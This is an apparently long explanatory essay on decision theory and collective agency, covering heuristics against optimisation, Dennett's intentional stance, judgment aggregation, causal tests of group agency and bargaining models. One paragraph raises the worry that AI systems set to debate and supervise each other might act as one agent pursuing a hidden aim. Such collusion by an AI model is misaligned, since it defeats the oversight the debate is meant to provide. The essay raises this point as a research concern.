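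The paper's 2006 draft, *1/N*, gives an example of what goes wrong. Two assets each return 8% a year on average, and their returns vary equally and nearly always move together (their correlation is 0.99). The best plan is to put half the money in each. But if an investor overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, at 9%, Markowitz's formula produces an absurd portfolio, in which she puts 635% of her money into the first asset and raises the extra by borrowing and selling holdings of the second worth 535% of her money.

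More data would improve the estimates, but Markowitz's method needs far more than the five or ten years of data that investors usually use. Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that the method needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets.

Many of the assets in these tests were collections of shares, such as whole industries or national markets. They were already diversified, so dividing money equally among them was safer than dividing it equally among single companies. Even so, the result has been hard to overturn. The finance researcher Bowei Li retested 13 methods that were supposed to beat equal division, using 6,000 sampled datasets on American shares. None consistently beat equal division, and they were significantly better in no more than 10% of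 the samples. Li attributes the earlier successes to the choice of data.

Methods between simple rules and full optimisation may be useful. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for strategies that account for how much each asset varies but ignore how the assets move together.

### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Parpart and colleagues deny that simple rules succeed because they are simple. In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a prior, meaning beliefs held before seeing the data, and revises it as data arrive. Parpart and colleagues start from a form of regression that chooses the weights to minimise

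(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

If θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior belief that the weights are small, so the data change them less. If the learner also knows which way each cue points, for example that having a football team is never evidence that a city is smaller, then all the weights shrink towards zero as the prior gets stronger, but the ratios between them approach 1. Only the ratios matter when comparing two cities, so in the limit every cue counts equally and the method becomes tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses only the information about overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best as its prior gets stronger.

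Parpart and colleagues then varied the strength of the prior on the 20 data sets from 1999. In every case, some intermediate strength did better than the simple rule at one extreme and ordinary regression at the other. The café example shows why. With 25 past Tuesdays, each of the manager's methods has a total error of 104. A forecast halfway between 50 and the average of those Tuesdays has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 1, so its total error is 102.

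This refutes the idea that throwing information away is valuable in itself. It is less clear whether it gives the manager a better method. Halfway is the best mixture only because the true average is 52, and she doesn't yet know that average. In the café that averages 72, she should almost ignore the round number. Parpart and colleagues found the best strengths by trying a range and seeing which predicted best. Their argument that more information always helps also assumes that the Bayesian model is "correctly specified". Some of the 14 investment models were Bayesian, and they failed to beat equal division.

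Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses something like their intermediate models, or uses simple rules because the better models are too hard to compute. If it uses simple rules, people do so for the traditional reason that they save effort, even though they lose some accuracy.

### Small worlds and large ones

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to choices such as bets on horses, where nobody knows the true odds and people have to supply their own probabilities. He worried about how anyone could arrive at the right prior probabilities. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside what he called a small world.

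*Making decisions in large worlds* explains the difference between small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world, you can always look before you leap. You can list everything that might happen, ask what you would believe after learning each thing, and remove any inconsistencies before you choose. Savage did this when he revised his inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles. In a large world, you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Gigerenzer and his colleagues similarly describe a small world as one in which the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities.

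*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* compares two design problems. A manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use geometry to find the best shape. An engineer designing a flight control system can't list all the conditions the aircraft will meet, so there may be no best design.

Binmore considers Bayesian decision theory as good a modelling tool as any available and doesn't conclude that people should abandon it, but he objects to the claim that it is the only rational way to decide in every situation. The 20 comparisons don't really show that take-the-best works in large worlds either, because researchers had already chosen the cues and laid out the options. They tested the rule when data were scarce, but not when nobody knew which facts were relevant.

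### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, some of them with William Macready. They imply that if every possible environment is given equal weight, all prediction methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen.

For example, suppose each of three days is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees the first two and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two days are, the third is wet in one sequence and dry in another. So every forecasting rule, whether it is "same as yesterday", "the opposite of yesterday" or a neural network, is right in exactly four of the eight sequences.

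The theorems therefore give no general advantage to simple or complex rules. Take-the-best wins in some environments because their structure suits it. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a mind needs a toolbox of specialised rules because no single strategy is always best. But a mind that switches between rules is following one larger rule, and the theorems apply to that too. The toolbox helps only if the mind has some information about which environment it is in.

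The theorems also have a limitation. If every sequence of weather were equally likely, past weather would not help us predict future weather, but in the real world it does. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simple environments, so some agents can score higher than others.

### Choosing the right rule

Someone who calculated which rule to use would first have to decide how to do that calculation, then how to make that decision, and so on without end. Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest three ways a mind can select a rule without calculating, though they admit that the process is far from fully understood.

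The first is through memory. Suppose a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 has to bet on Andy Roddick or Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can bet on the name she recognises. If she has heard of both but knows nothing else, she can bet on the name that comes to mind faster. She can use take-the-best only if she remembers some facts about them. (Roddick won. At the 2003 and 2005 tournaments, betting on the recognised name did at least as well as the official rankings.)

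Feedback also affects which rules people use, as they come to use a rule more often when it has worked before. The structure of the environment matters too. Recognising a Swiss city's name is a good guide to its population, with a validity of 86%, but almost useless for judging its distance from Interlaken, with a validity of 51%. In an experiment by the psychologist Rüdiger Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition when judging population and 54% when judging distance.

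Evidence like Pohl's is important because ecological rationality could otherwise become as empty as the claim that everything maximises something. After any success, a theorist can say that the rule suited the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore want researchers to predict where people will use a rule, and to test it against rival rules for each person separately. Averaging across people can make two groups that use different rules look like one group that uses a compromise.

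### What counts as doing better?

Each of these comparisons needed a standard for judging the methods. Czerlinski and her colleagues counted correct answers, and DeMiguel and colleagues measured returns, risk and trading. The results are evidence against optimising as a way to make decisions, but much weaker evidence against having an objective by which to judge them. Someone who wants to be right about cities as often as possible has a good reason to use take-the-best when data are scarce. An observer could describe her as maximising accuracy, even though the rule she uses doesn't maximise anything.

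The results weaken one argument for the predictive claim that capable agents tend to become maximisers, which is that competition favours agents that estimate and optimise because doing so always gives the best results. In investing, competition may favour agents that don't try to estimate or optimise.

Todd and Gigerenzer judge rules by speed and frugality as well as accuracy, but they don't say how to weigh the three against each other. Take-the-best was more accurate than regression on new cases and used fewer cues, so we can rank it above regression without weighing accuracy against frugality. Minimalist used fewer than a third as many cues as regression but was three points less accurate. To rank those two, we would have to decide how much accuracy we would give up to look up fewer cues.

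They also see an advantage in basing a decision on one good reason when the reasons can't be measured on a common scale, as with friendship and money. But the success of take-the-best on cities doesn't show that it settles such conflicts well. We can check in a census whether Hamburg is larger than Cologne, but we have no comparable way to check whether someone was right to put a friend before a fee.

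Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. Minimalist, a simple rule that picks its cues at random, can judge city A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, yet it gets 65% of new cases right. Binmore describes a gambler who bets at roulette because she feels lucky. Her bets can satisfy all of Savage's axioms for consistent choice even though they lose money on average.

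## When do several parts count as one agent?

A gambler is one agent, whatever rule she bets by. It is harder to say whether an ant colony is one agent or thousands, or whether a company is an agent at all. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't settle these cases, because it applies to anything that takes in observations and produces actions, and someone must first decide where that thing begins and ends.

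### The intentional stance

An influential answer comes from the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you find out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs.

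Suppose someone overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone. Her caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. A physicist who knew the position of every atom could predict this too, but only by calculating, among much else, how the car slows at a crossroads five miles away and so avoids a crash.

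Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

The intentional stance seems to count far too many things as agents. A lectern, for example, does exactly what it would do if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett answers that taking the stance towards the lectern doesn't help us predict anything new, since we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. The same answer applies to the stone that maximises its reward by lying still.

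Dennett argues that agency does not depend on how ignorant the observer is. He imagines Martians who can predict people atom by atom and never need to think of them as having beliefs. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his finger on the dial. But in his view they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, even another person's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

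### A thermostat, an ant colony and a company

A thermostat barely passes Dennett's test. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, but anyone who knows how it works can predict this from the design stance too. Dennett points out that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about heat only because someone has attached it to a boiler. Suppose engineers gave it a way to see when occupants are shivering, some facts about geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, it would become harder to use for anything but heating, and we would have more reason to say that it had beliefs about the room.

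*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a further condition, unity. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food unifies these cases. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already unifies the cases without mentioning a "desire".

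An ant colony is a better candidate. In the late 1980s biologists in Brussels gave colonies of Argentine ants two routes to some food, one twice as long as the other. Ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the strongest trail. Those that took the short route got back sooner, so its scent built up faster, and soon most of the colony was using it. No ant had compared the routes, but someone who treated the colony as an agent that wanted food quickly would have predicted the result. The same person would have been wrong about a second experiment, in which the biologists opened the short route only after the ants had used the long one for half an hour. Most of the ants stayed on the long route because its scent was already so strong.

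People naturally treat companies as agents. If an airline wants profit and expects a busy holiday, we can predict that it will raise its fares, and the prediction would hold even if everyone in the pricing department were replaced. Treating a company as one agent works less well when its sales staff promise customers a delivery date that its engineers know is impossible. The company then seems to believe both that it can deliver on time and that it can't. Dennett says that when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs she has. In the company's case, an observer can often predict more by treating the two departments as separate agents.

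### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that deciding whether something is an agent requires making other choices first. They take four properties of an agent from earlier work in philosophy and biology, and use the term "reference frame" for the choices an observer must make to check for those properties.

1. A boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. If she is feeling her way with it in the dark, we might count it as part of her, but not if she is carrying it home for the fire. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and moving the boundary can change which policy is best.
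2. Being the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings itself, whereas a wall falls down because a wrecking ball hits it. To separate such cases in general, an observer needs a causal model, and sometimes one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent where another doesn't.
3. A goal. Because of the triviality problem, even a rock could have one, perhaps to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle for excluding goals like this, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's question of whether the description is useful.
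4. Adaptation. Suppose a chess program always makes the same move in the same position. It adapts to its opponent if any change in its moves counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule for choosing them counts.

The term "reference frame" comes from physics. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and both statements are true. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rules yet, and they say a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their claim are still to come.

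Abel and colleagues' argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They claim that every measurement of agency depends on a frame, but in support they sometimes claim only that two plausible frames disagree in some cases. People may agree about a bird's agency under any frame they would seriously consider. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they suggest that observers might choose the frame that predicts or explains best. If observers did so, the choice would be no more arbitrary than Dennett's pattern in the stock market.

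### How cells act as one animal

Even an animal is a collective. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, point out that an animal's cells descend from organisms that lived alone, and that those cells contain parts descended from free-living bacteria. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the skin and muscle cells that touch the lever aren't the gut cells that first receive the nutrients. Only the rat as a whole both performs the action and gets the reward, so its body must have some way to determine which of its cells' activities to reinforce.

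To explain how cells become one individual, Watson and Levin emphasise communication, especially the electrical signals that many kinds of cells, not only nerve cells, send each other. They call these signals a "cognitive glue". Shared genes don't explain it, because the bacteria in a colony can be genetically identical without forming an individual, and a planarian, a kind of flatworm, is an individual even though its cells differ genetically.

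They give three kinds of evidence. One is that groups of cells can reach the same result in different ways. About eight cells normally surround the channel of a newt's kidney tubule. When biologists made the cells larger, fewer of them built a tubule of the same width, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself to do it. We can predict the width of the tubule without knowing how many cells will build it, much as we can predict the stockbroker's order without knowing which finger he will use. (A sceptic could still take the design stance and say that the cells stop when feedback tells them the tubule is wide enough.)

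The second is that changing the signals can change the result. A planarian normally has one head, but a brief change to its electrical signals can give it two. If researchers then cut up the worm, the pieces also grow into two-headed worms. Further rounds of cutting keep producing two-headed worms until another electrical change reverses the effect, although the worm's genes stay the same throughout.

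The third is cancer. Cells that lose their electrical connection to the surrounding tissue often stop maintaining the organ and start to multiply and spread. Researchers have suppressed tumours by forcing the cells to reconnect, even when the cells carried strong cancer-causing mutations.

But not every connection makes a group into an individual. Watson and Levin think it matters whether the best action for one part depends on what the others are doing. Suppose two people are pushing a broken-down car. Each push achieves more if the other person is pushing too, but each should push in any case, so we can judge them separately. Now suppose they are carrying a wardrobe downstairs. One has to walk forwards and the other backwards, and it doesn't matter which. Whether one of them should walk backwards depends on which way the other is walking, so we can only judge them together. A network needs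 at least one layer between its input and output to represent this kind of dependence.

Watson and Levin also explain how the connections might form when nobody rewards the whole group. If part B does well whenever it is active, it can gain by becoming more sensitive to part A, which helps to activate it. The two then tend to be active together. When many parts adjust their connections like this, the network learns from its past, as a brain does when connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. Computer models of ecosystems have shown this kind of learning, but they have not shown separate organisms becoming a new individual. Watson and Levin describe their wider theory as speculative.

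### Three judges and a contract

Groups often combine their members' views by voting, which can leave the group with a set of views that no reasonable person would hold. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a court with three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
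|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. This happens because only Judge 3 belongs to both the majority that finds a valid contract and the majority that finds a breach. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the contract and the breach separately and infers liability from the results.

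Legal scholars discovered the problem in court cases. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that gives reasons for its decisions. It resembles the cycle in the company board's majority preferences, except that the directors want different things, while these judges may all want only to apply the law correctly.

### Why no voting rule escapes

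List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule won't solve the problem. They want the group's judgments to be complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). Their theorem is that no procedure can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain. The procedure works for every combination of views, provided that each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
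- Anonymity. It makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on its members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court example proves the theorem for three people. Anonymity and systematicity require the same verdict on any two propositions with the same number of supporters. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "he is not liable" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them is too, because by completeness the court must then accept that he is liable, which implies that there was a valid contract.

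Any group of two or more can split into threes, pairs or both. If each three votes like the judges, and in each pair one member thinks there was a contract and a breach while the other thinks there was neither, the three propositions still have equal support.

*Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes this as the first of many impossibility theorems, and a later one has become the standard result. Groups that want consistent views therefore have to give something up. List and Pettit discuss four practical options.

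| What the group gives up | What it does instead |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members talk until their views are similar enough for majority voting to work |
| Anonymity | One person or a small body, such as a company's directors, has the final say |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and accept whatever follows |
| Completeness | The group takes a position only when support is very strong |

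The first option works if the group has an odd number of members who can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The member in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority views are as consistent as hers. The last option avoids contradictions but can leave the group unable to decide. With three connected questions, a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes, so our court would decide nothing.

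### A view that no member holds

Voting on the premises can have stranger results. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
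|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

If the company reasons from its majority views on the premises, it will give up the pay rise, although every member opposes doing so. It could keep the rise and reject a premise instead, but it would hold a view about the danger, the guard or the loss that most of its members reject. A group that answers all four questions consistently has to overrule a majority on at least one of them.

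A group's earlier decisions can gradually limit what it can say later, whatever most of its members now think. A political party might vote by majority in January to promise tax cuts, and in June to promise more spending on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, it can accept them or go back on a promise. If it ignores those promises, people won't be able to rely on what it says.

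Pettit's *Groups with Minds of their Own* concludes that some groups are minded in a way "starkly discontinuous with the mentality of their members". List and Pettit later developed the idea in *Group Agency*, where they argue, in the words of LSE's *Now available* (2011), that group agents really exist "over and above the individual agents who compose them". According to the review of *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, though, they deny that a group agent needs anything more than coordinated dispositions in its members. The members' attitudes and rules determine what the group thinks, but the group's view on a question can differ from the members' views on it.

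Flanagan (2018) objects that a group can't give first-person testimony about its intentions. When a person tells us what she intends, we needn't know what led her to intend it. With a group, it seems that we have to look at whatever determined the intention, namely its members' attitudes. On Dennett's view, however, testimony is only one kind of evidence. If lawyers can predict a court's next ruling from its published reasons, without knowing how each judge voted, they have learned what the court thinks.

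### One decision-maker in a causal model

Dennett doesn't say exactly how to test whether a group is predictable as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that uses two causal models. The detailed model contains every member of the group, and the simpler one replaces them with a single decision-maker with one goal. The researcher also specifies how to translate events and interventions (changes made from outside, such as a new tax) from the detailed model into the simpler one.

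The group is a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose we make a change in the detailed model, let the members respond, and translate the result into the simpler model. We should get the same result if we translate the change first and then let the single decision-maker respond. This must hold for every intervention the translation covers, so the test is more demanding than finding a goal that fits the group's past behaviour.

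Any behaviour could be explained as that of a decision-maker that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would change its policy in at least some circumstances. An ordinary thermostat fails this requirement. If someone rewired the boiler so that closing the switch cooled the room, the thermostat would still close it whenever the room got cold.

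Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never change their policies can't add up to a non-trivial agent. The main condition is that the simpler model keeps all the information that the group's decision depends on. If each ant follows a fixed rule for life, the colony can't count as a non-trivial agent under such a model, even if it seems to find food cleverly.

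### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the critic's is to predict reward accurately. Neither part has the objective of maximising reward itself, but the system as a whole seems to.

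Suppose a chef wants only to serve whatever the restaurant's taster says will earn the most tips, and the taster wants only to be right. Soup leaves 20% of tables happy and stew leaves 70% happy. Happy tables tip 90% of the time, and unhappy tables tip 10% of the time.

- For soup, the taster predicts tips from 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of tables.
- For stew, the taster predicts tips from 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of tables.

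The chef serves stew. Suppose a better recipe then lets soup leave 80% of tables happy. The taster's prediction for soup rises to 74%, and the chef switches to soup. A single restaurateur trying to maximise tips would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a system that makes one decision at a time. The actor and critic together choose as a single reward-maximising agent would, no matter how an intervention changes the effects of the actions or the rewards they bring.

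This solves a puzzle about incentives. The system as a whole seems to have an incentive to change its surroundings to get more reward. But when researchers applied a standard method for finding incentives in a causal diagram, they found no such incentive in either the actor or the critic. Other researchers had suggested in 2023 treating the two as a single agent, but they hadn't shown why this was legitimate.

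The result depends on the critic working as intended. If a soup manufacturer bribes the taster, the chef will serve soup that earns fewer tips. The one-agent model can't predict this because it doesn't represent the taster separately. The actor and critic therefore count as one agent for some interventions and as two for others, which is an example of what Abel and colleagues mean by a choice of variables.

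Whether two agents form one collective agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want. Suppose two friends each get 2 points if they both go to the better of two cafés, 1 point if they both go to the worse one, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other to go to the worse café, both will go there, because going to the better one alone would earn nothing. A single agent in charge of both would always send them to the better café. The friends would act like that single agent if each assumed that the other would adapt to their choice, because both would then pick the better café.

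### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also used a simulation to ask how nearly a country behaves like one agent under different voting rules. Their 1,000 simulated citizens live in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Pollution brings some benefit at home, but the benefit falls off, and everyone suffers from the total.

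The researchers lowered citizens' liking for pollution (the number a) by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. For each change, they calculated where the votes would settle if every citizen responded as well as possible to everyone else. They then tried to predict the results with a model in which each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict the change in a country from the changes in its citizens, and tested it on another 500.

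They compared three voting rules. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one citizen picked by chance decides for each country. The baseline in the table ignores the changes in preferences and always predicts the same pollution as before. (For the random dictator, that means the average over different dictators.)

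| Voting rule | Error with one agent per country | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was certain to be good, because when citizens' utility functions all have this form, their total has it too. A country that maximises the total is therefore exactly the kind of agent the model assumes, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The model also fitted median voting well, which is a better test because a good fit wasn't guaranteed.

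A country ruled by randomly drawn dictators shows that a group needs some stability to count as one agent. Each dictator is a maximiser, but the next one may have different preferences, and no single utility function for the country can predict who it will be.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. They made every citizen a perfect maximiser and drew everyone's preferences from the same narrow ranges, so the results are about voting rules, not real countries. A bad fit would also be hard to interpret, since a country might pursue a goal that this formula can't express.

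### Is prediction too cheap a test?

Many philosophers think that acting together requires more than predictable behaviour. John Searle compared people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make the same movements in a ballet. Only the dancers are acting together, because each intends "we are doing this" and not just "I am doing this". For Michael Bratman, two people paint a house together only if each intends that they paint it, their plans for the details fit together, and each knows about the other's intentions. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, likewise contrasts group agency in List and Pettit's sense with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals come to synchronise their intentions. By Searle's or Bratman's standard, the chef and the taster aren't a collective agent, since neither needs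 to intend anything about the restaurant as a whole.

Jørgensen and colleagues reply that they are asking a different question. In their "black-box" approach, they consider whether treating a group as an agent predicts its behaviour, and ignore what its members think about each other. They don't claim that this covers everything philosophers mean by agency. They add that accounts based on shared intentions generally lack the mathematics needed to identify collective agents rigorously.

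They also have a practical reason for setting shared intentions aside. They worry that several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has individually. For example, one proposal for supervising AI is to make two systems debate so that each exposes the other's mistakes. This could fail if the two behaved like one agent with a different aim, and a supervisor would want to know about that whether or not the systems had anything like a shared intention.

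Prediction is also harder than it looks when it is tested with interventions. Someone who only watches can't tell Searle's runners from his dancers. But the runners will change direction if we move the shelter and stop if we stop the rain, while the dancers will carry on as before in both cases.

But tests of this kind don't detect the intentions themselves, which matter for some purposes. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether groups and AI systems could themselves be responsible for what they do, and predicting their behaviour well doesn't obviously answer that. Nor does it establish what the members owe each other. A dancer who walks off in the middle of the ballet has let the others down, unlike a runner who turns back for her umbrella.

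## Can one agent contain conflicting aims?

A country can act as one agent even though its citizens disagree, and a person may be able to act as one even though her desires conflict. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent on its own. When a child plays with blocks, for example, one process works to build a tower and another works to knock it down. Researchers now call such parts subagents when it is useful to describe them as having their own aims or beliefs.

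An agent with conflicting desires can still maximise a single objective if it weighs them by a fixed rule, because the rule combines them into one quantity. Such desires are a problem for the single-objective view if agents have no such rule, or would do better without one.

### Fifty now or 100 later

The psychiatrist George Ainslie found the conflict between what a person wants at one time and what she wants at another. In a simple version of his account, people value a future reward like this:

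value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a woman can have £50 now or £100 in three days. The £50 is worth 50 to her and the £100 is worth 100/4 = 25, so she takes the £50. If we add ten days to both delays, she prefers the £100.

| When the £50 arrives | When the £100 arrives | Value of the £50 | Value of the £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | In 3 days | 50 | 25 |
| In 2 days | In 5 days | 16.7 | 16.7 |
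| In 10 days | In 13 days | 4.5 | 7.1 |

So she plans to wait for the £100, but changes her mind when the £50 is less than two days away. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of the curve. An agent that discounts by a constant factor γ, as in reinforcement learning, never changes its mind this way. Each extra day of delay multiplies both values by γ, so the reward that is worth more today is worth more however far away the two rewards are.

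On any one day, the formula gives the woman a complete ranking of her options. But no single ranking of these two payments fits her choices from day to day, so Ainslie treats her as a series of selves with different interests. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* summarises his view of the will as "a bargaining situation" among interests that compete over time and partly cooperate.

One self can tie the hands of the next, for instance by putting the £50 in an account that she can't open for a fortnight. The selves can also cooperate by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose she can have £60 today or £100 tomorrow, and the same choice comes up every other day, four times in all. Taken singly, £60 today beats £100 tomorrow by 60 to 50. Taken as a series, patience wins:

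- Always taking the £60 is worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6.
- Always waiting is worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2.

Experimenters have found that people are less impulsive when they make a whole series of choices at once. But the bargain is fragile, because today's self would most like to take the £60 now and have the later selves wait, an outcome it values at 114.2. Each later self will be in the same position when its turn comes.

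### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Suppose instead that the subagents have stable utility functions and want to act together. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what the resulting group must look like, under four assumptions. Every member satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So does the group. The members agree about probabilities. And the group respects unanimity, so if every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, the group does too. The theorem is that the group then maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

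U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The proof uses coin tosses. Because the group respects unanimity, its utility for an option can depend only on the members' utilities for it. Each member's utility for a fair coin toss between two options is the average of that member's utilities for the two. The group also maximises expected utility, so its utility for the toss must be the average of its own utilities for the two options. The formula for the group's utility must therefore turn averages of the members' utilities into averages of the group's, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) always does this.

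Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that this leaves a coalition with too few choices. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get, and they have ten slices to share. A group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities has three possibilities:

1. Alice's weight is larger, and she gets all ten slices.
2. Bob's weight is larger, and he gets all ten.
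3. The weights are equal, and the group doesn't care who gets the cake.

Bob would refuse to join the first group, and Alice would refuse to join the second. The third might share the cake evenly, but the smallest incentive could lead it to give the whole cake to one of them. No choice of weights makes the group prefer the compromise, as with the driverless taxi that had to be both safe and punctual.

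Tossing a coin to decide whether Alice or Bob gets a whole cake seems fairer than giving it to either of them outright. But a group that prefers the toss to both sure outcomes breaks the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third option into two gambles shouldn't change which one the group prefers. Suppose the group likes "all to Bob" at least as much as "all to Alice". Mixing each of these half and half with "all to Bob" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the coin toss. By independence, the group must then like "all to Bob" at least as much as the toss. If the group favours Alice instead, the same argument shows that it must like "all to Alice" at least as much as the toss.

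### Atlanta or Boston?

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant concludes that the axiom is wrong. He imagines a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, and since his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then he learns he has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would love and she would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because the 80% chance of California already tilts the overall plan in his favour.

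Garrabrant's alternative to adding utilities amounts, in the simplest case, to multiplying the members' expected utilities. This favours balance, because the product is small whenever either factor is small. In an example with made-up utilities, California is worth 2 to her and 10 to him.

| Plan | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 6 | **12** |
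| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.4 | **20.2** |

Mixing an 80% chance of California into both options has reversed the couple's preference, which independence forbids. (An equally weighted sum picks Boston both times, by 8 to 6 and by 11.2 to 10.8.)

It seems someone could exploit the couple. Once the job has fallen through, they are bound for Atlanta, but a couple who had never heard of California would choose Boston, so they might pay a penny to switch. Garrabrant says they wouldn't, because they made a fair plan and are keeping to it. The woman with the house and the flat used the same defence when she kept track of what she had turned down, and Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies here too. The defence is harder to accept for the couple, because she was remembering a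 house she had really owned, while the man in the couple has to count a life in California that never happened.

Garrabrant's critics think the couple can be fair without giving up the independence axiom. One proposed satisfying the axiom by treating "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes, with different utilities. Defenders of the Allais choices do the same when they distinguish two kinds of "nothing", and the proposal risks the same triviality problem. I think it is reasonable here if the couple really care how they came to be in Atlanta.

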